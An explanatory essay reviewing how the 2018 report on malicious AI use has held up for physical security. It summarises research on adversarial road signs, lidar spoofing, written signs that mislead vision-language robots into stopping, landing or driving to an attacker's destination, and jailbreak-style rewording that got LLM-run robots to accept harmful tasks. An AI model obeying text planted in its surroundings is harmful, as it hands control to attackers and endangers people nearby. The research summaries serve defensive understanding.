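Defences have improved, at least in small tests. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers attached patches to a real speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four standard models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the defence did so in 12. The researchers did not redesign the attack to beat the defence, though a determined attacker would presumably try to.

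### Deceiving lidar and robots that read

Many driverless vehicles also use lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Researchers have made lidar systems miss real objects and detect ones that don't exist. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported hiding objects from a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h with a success rate of at least 96% (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). They ran the tests on a private road with a licensed human driver, and limited some to 5 km/h to avoid damage.

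In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used only mirrors to cause false emergency braking on an experimental vehicle, so attacks don't always need lasers or other electronics. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) disrupted a machine's estimate of its own position. They also developed a defence that checks the lidar against the vehicle's motion sensors.

Better AI doesn't remove all of these weaknesses. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) used recorded drives to simulate lidar attacks on nine detection models. Models that did better on normal data tended to be better at detecting vehicles the attack tried to hide, but they were more likely to accept phantom vehicles as real. Zhang and colleagues traced this to a common training technique that inserts recorded objects into new scenes. Together with the results on sign memory, this suggests that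 phantom objects could be a more persistent problem than hidden ones. A phantom obstacle usually makes a car brake, which can be dangerous in fast traffic but is probably less dangerous than failing to detect a real obstacle.

The newest attacks use written words to mislead experimental robots that rely on vision-language models. These models take in images and text and produce text, such as a decision to stop or land, and they may treat writing in the scene as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of several systems. In simulation, their highest success rates were 95.5% against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving system and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, they succeeded more than 87% of the time.

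Signs with simple commands often failed. In one example, the driving system stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed. The successful signs were found through repeated testing, and Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker could query the model beforehand and knew its standing instructions. But the attacker needs no access to the robot itself, and robots that read better might be easier to mislead this way.

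Household robots have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests misleading labels on robots that handle objects. It cites a study of 99 vision-language models in which such text reduced accuracy by 26% on average. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers led a simulated self-driving system to a destination of their choosing on 34 of 39 routes. Criminals could use such an attack for kidnapping or theft, but there is no sign that any have tried.

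### Could one attack disable a whole fleet?

The 2018 report warned that robots sharing a server or running identical software could all fail together. In its worst case, an attack on a server directing autonomous weapons might make them fire on their own side or on civilians. Nothing like this is known to have happened. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently had no radio link, so there was no central server to attack during the flight.

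Deceptive road signs are a poor way to attack a fleet. One altered sign might affect every passing car of a vulnerable model, but an attacker would have to alter signs in many places to affect cars across a city. Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that the signs would often not affect cars of other makes.

Software flaws spread more easily. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record of one flaw in Unitree robots, notes that all the company's models run software derived from the same code. Makris and Finisterre also warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) described an attack that could spread this way. These findings make it plausible that an attacker could cause a whole fleet to fail, but the known takeovers of Ecovacs robots took place in separate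 homes over several days.

The best real example of simultaneous failure was accidental. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said a surge in these requests caused delays.

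Nobody attacked the cars, but this still supports the report's reasoning about shared dependence, because they met the same unusual conditions at the same time and relied on the same limited staff. However, the cars mostly failed by standing still. To cause a mass crash, an attacker would have to make them move dangerously, which is much harder than overloading the staff.

### Driverless vehicles as weapons

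At a University College London workshop in February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government rated 18 types of AI-enabled crime. The results, published in 2020, put driverless vehicles used as weapons and the disruption of AI-controlled systems among the six most serious. Fake audio and video ranked highest, according to the Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime*, which adds that vehicles have long been used to deliver explosives and as weapons of terror themselves.

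Participants sorted the crimes by harm, benefit to the criminal, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to stop. The organisers added the first two scores together, did the same with the other two, and ranked each crime by the lower total, so a devastating crime couldn't rank highly if it seemed almost impossible. But the sorting method forced participants to spread the crimes across a scale, so a high rank meant a crime was more worrying than the others, not that it was likely.

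Almost eight years later, fake audio and video are common in crime, but there is no known terrorist attack with a driverless vehicle. The workshop considered crimes up to 15 years ahead, to 2034. Attackers have continued to drive vehicles themselves, as did the man who killed 14 people with a pickup truck in New Orleans on 1 January 2025.

A self-driving car offers little to an attacker who is prepared to die or be arrested. It would be more useful to one who wanted to escape or to send several vehicles at once, but that attacker would first have to obtain them. Companies such as Waymo keep control of their taxis and can withdraw them from service, and privately owned cars with driver assistance generally still need a driver at the wheel. Both obstacles would weaken if people could buy cars that could drive with nobody inside.

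Smaller robots are easier to buy, and an attacker could use one without hacking it, as in the report's story about the cleaning robot in Berlin. Robots run by language models might refuse a harmful instruction, but this protection is unreliable. In tests in 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania worded requests so that the models controlling three robotic systems accepted harmful tasks. A person who only wants a robot to carry a bomb to a fixed place may not need a language model.

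## What became of the report's proposed defences?

Governments have strengthened several of the defences that the 2018 report discussed, but mainly to counter ordinary drones. The report's ideas for controlling AI itself have affected chatbots much more than armed machines.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* described seven points of control, places in the chain from manufacturer to target where someone could make an attack harder. Manufacturers could protect their robots better against hacking and tampering. Distributors could restrict sales of potentially lethal drones, much as shops restrict gun sales. Companies that host powerful AI systems could decide who uses them. Drone users could face registration, training and no-fly zones. Governments could agree on rules for autonomous weapons. Owners of likely targets could install physical defences, and the authorities could keep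 explosives away from attackers.

The failed drone plots suggest that controls on explosives and ordinary police work still stop many attackers. For instance, the man arrested over the 2024 plot against a Tennessee power station had been planning it with undercover FBI employees.

### Manufacturers and no-fly zones

The report argued that drone manufacturing was easier to govern than AI software because a few companies dominated it. The Chinese company DJI had about 70% of the global consumer drone market. It was still the world's largest drone maker in August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026).

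In 2013, DJI introduced software that used satellite positioning to keep its drones away from places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. It stopped enforcing these no-fly zones in the United States on 13 January 2025. A pilot who approaches one now gets a warning but can keep flying. DJI (2025) explained that pilots bear the final responsibility for their flights, and that aviation authorities now have their own maps and rules. The company had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

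DJI also pointed to remote identification, which works like a number plate sent by radio. US rules require most registered drones to broadcast an identity, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. This helps police find a careless hobbyist but is much less useful against an attacker, who can build a drone without it or may not mind being identified afterwards.

DJI's old no-fly zones wouldn't have stopped a determined attacker, since the company designed them to prevent accidental intrusions. But they did hinder people with no technical skill and an unmodified drone. The 2018 report proposed that manufacturers raise the skill an attack requires, and removing the zones slightly lowers it.

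The US government has taken a blunter approach to manufacturers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve almost any product that emits radio signals before it goes on sale. In December 2025 it stopped approving new foreign-made drones and important parts such as motors, batteries and flight controllers. In the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), security agencies justified the decision by arguing that making drones in the United States would reduce the risk of attacks and spying, including at World Cup and Olympic venues. They also worried that someone could disable foreign drones through software updates.

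Drones that already had approval remain legal to fly, as McNabb (2025) explains in *FCC Adds Foreign-Made Drones and Components to Covered List*. Manufacturers can apply for exemptions only if they commit to moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. By then, the restrictions also covered advanced robots made abroad.

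These limits might make it harder for a foreign government to subvert machines that Americans rely on, and the flaws in Unitree's robots show this concern is reasonable. But the limits do little about a terrorist who buys a drone, because an American drone can carry a bomb too. The FCC has also given online marketplaces new duties, but these apply to banned equipment rather than suspicious customers.

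### Police powers

Until December 2025, only federal agencies had explicit legal authority to shoot down, hack or jam drones in the United States, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*, so police could do little about a suspicious drone over a stadium. By then, Americans had registered almost 800,000 drones.

Congress changed this with the SAFER SKIES Act. Trained state and local police may now detect and track drones and, in limited circumstances, disable or seize ones that pose a credible threat. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) summarises the detailed rules, which cover training, approved equipment, reporting and privacy. The government released them on 1 July 2026, almost three weeks after the men's football World Cup began in North America. According to the law firm Holland & Knight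 (2026), the main protections already in place included flight bans around matches, with penalties of up to $100,000, though these fines presumably deter hobbyists more than people planning a bombing.

Deliberately jamming radio signals is normally illegal in the United States. The day after the rules came out, the FCC ruled that police may jam drones under the new Act, according to its fact sheet *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that its position conflicts with court precedent and the commission's own earlier interpretation of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

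Money may be a bigger obstacle. Federal funding for this work totals $500 million across 2026 and 2027, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so an even split would give each about $28,000. The government will presumably concentrate the money on big cities and events, which are already better protected than most other targets.

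Some drones would also be unaffected. Jamming a pilot's link would have done nothing to the ones that struck Zaporizhzhia, for example.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Armies already have the legal authority to stop drones, so they worry more about the cost. Suppose each drone costs the attacker *a* dollars, and the defenders fire *k* interceptors at it, each costing *d* dollars. If they stop a share *p* of the drones, they spend *kd/p* for each one they stop. The cost-exchange ratio, which divides that spending by the price of a drone, is therefore *kd/(pa)*.

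Most published estimates put the cost of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities between $20,000 and $50,000, so $35,000 is a reasonable middle figure. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Ukrainian companies make small interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, for around $2,500 each. The table uses these prices for an attack by 200 drones, which costs the attacker $7 million. It assumes that each missile has an 80% chance of success and each interceptor drone has a 50% chance, independent of other attempts.

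| Defence | Drones stopped | Drones that get through | Defender's total cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile per drone | 160 | 40 | $800 million | 143 |
| One interceptor drone per drone | 100 | 100 | $500,000 | 0.14 |
| Three interceptor drones per drone | 175 | 25 | $1.5 million | 0.24 |

Defenders using missiles spend over a hundred times as much as the attacker and still let 40 drones through. With three cheap interceptors per drone, they stop more of the attack and spend less than the attacker. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised the question of whether drones that catch other drones would be prohibitively expensive, and Ukraine's clearly are not.

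The calculation leaves out radar, crews and the damage from drones that get through, which could easily exceed $1.5 million. Real defences also mix several methods. On the night in November 2024 when Russia launched 188 drones, *p* was about 0.91 by Ukraine's figures. False satellite signals stopped more than half of the drones that failed to get through, at very little cost per drone.

Cheap interceptors do little to protect a street market. If nobody there has a radar or an interceptor, *p* is zero whatever the interceptor costs. Somebody would have to notice the drone within a minute or two and then bring it down without dropping it, and perhaps a bomb, on the crowd.

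The gap between attack and defence that the authors predicted has therefore narrowed in Ukraine, at least against slow long-range drones. It probably grew in American public places until 2025, because drones kept improving while most police had no power to stop them, but few attackers have taken advantage of the gap there.

### Talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" called a strong ban on autonomous weapons unlikely in the near term because important states opposed one. Nearly nine years later, there is still no ban.

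States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from informal meetings in 2014 to a formal group of government experts, which the treaty's members agreed to set up in 2016. In 2023 the members told the group to work out elements of an agreement without deciding in advance what form it would take, according to a United Nations document (2025). The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision.

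A review conference in Geneva in November 2026 could have turned the discussions into treaty negotiations. Halfway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

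The wording then got weaker in stages. By Thursday evening, delegates were discussing whether to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up the commitment to a protocol and offered to negotiate an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included negotiations and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

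Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia, though the specific objections he describes from the final night were Russia's. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The agreed process could still produce such rules, but either the United States or Russia can veto them.

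Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. A treaty also wouldn't bind terrorists, and "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" expresses doubt that arms control would stop motivated non-state actors. It might still reduce the number of autonomous weapons that such groups could buy, steal or copy.

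### The four recommendations and openness

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four formal recommendations, which were much more general than its points of control. It asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. It also recommended that the AI field borrow good practices from areas such as computer security and bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

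AI companies have most clearly taken up red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the leading companies now do this routinely before releasing a model. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and its researchers test companies' models, which is close to the collaboration the report recommended. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it was worried about misuse. Many more people take part in debates about AI now than in 2018, though probably more because of ChatGPT's popularity than because of any recommendation.

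Little of this work dealt with drones or robots. OpenAI worried mainly that GPT-2 could be used to produce fake and abusive text, and red teams have concentrated on what chatbots might tell people or help them hack. Exceptions include the University of Pennsylvania's tests of robots run by language models.

The report's most contentious suggestion was that researchers might sometimes delay or withhold publication of their results. One objection is that restrictions slow research down, because scientists build on each other's papers and code, and could give companies a respectable excuse for keeping commercial secrets. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged the benefits of openness and proposed no specific restrictions, only a discussion of when the risks might outweigh those benefits. It said that concerns about misuse should not be an excuse for more secrecy than necessary,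 and that anyone who restricts publication should explain why in public.

That reply is sensible, but it leaves open how much restrictions would achieve. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" doubts that limits on code could fully succeed, since some people wouldn't comply and well-resourced attackers could steal it, but suggests they might reduce the risk from less capable attackers. Even that looks difficult for physical attacks, because the report says anyone could already find open-source software for face detection, navigation and coordinating robots in 2018.

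### Central access and its limits

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also suggested central access, in which a company offers an AI capability as a hosted service and keeps the underlying system to itself. The company can then set terms and cut off customers who break them.

In January 2025, OpenAI cut off access for an engineer known online as STS 3D. He had connected ChatGPT to a motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired in response to spoken commands, and videos of it had spread widely. OpenAI said he had broken its rules against using its services to develop weapons. He wasn't known to be planning an attack. He kept the rifle and the mount, and could presumably have replaced ChatGPT with a model that ran on his own computer.

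Central access did not prevent an explosion in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel just before it blew up, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given publicly available information and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. If so, he might have learned nearly as much from a web search. Investigators later said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also consulted an AI chat program about explosives.

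The 2018 report's section on physical security describes AI built into machines, where it steers a drone or recognises a victim. It doesn't cover attacks like these, in which a chatbot advises a person who then does everything by hand. A chatbot's provider can refuse dangerous questions and ban people who ask them, but it first has to recognise the danger, which is hard because curious people and novelists also ask about explosives.

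Providers have no such control over models that anyone can download. Once somebody has a copy, the developer can't see what they ask or cut them off. The same applies to software inside a weapon, such as the target-recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia drone. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" anticipated part of this problem, asking how access could stay centralized as computers improved and more people could run AI tools themselves.

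Providers can also struggle to hold a government to their terms. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2018 report, wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk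 Designation Upheld* (2026).

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Central access depends on that ability. US security agencies had raised a similar concern about foreign drones that somebody could disable with a software update. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" warned that central systems become more dangerous if somebody compromises them, but it mostly treated a company's continuing control over its product as a way to prevent misuse.
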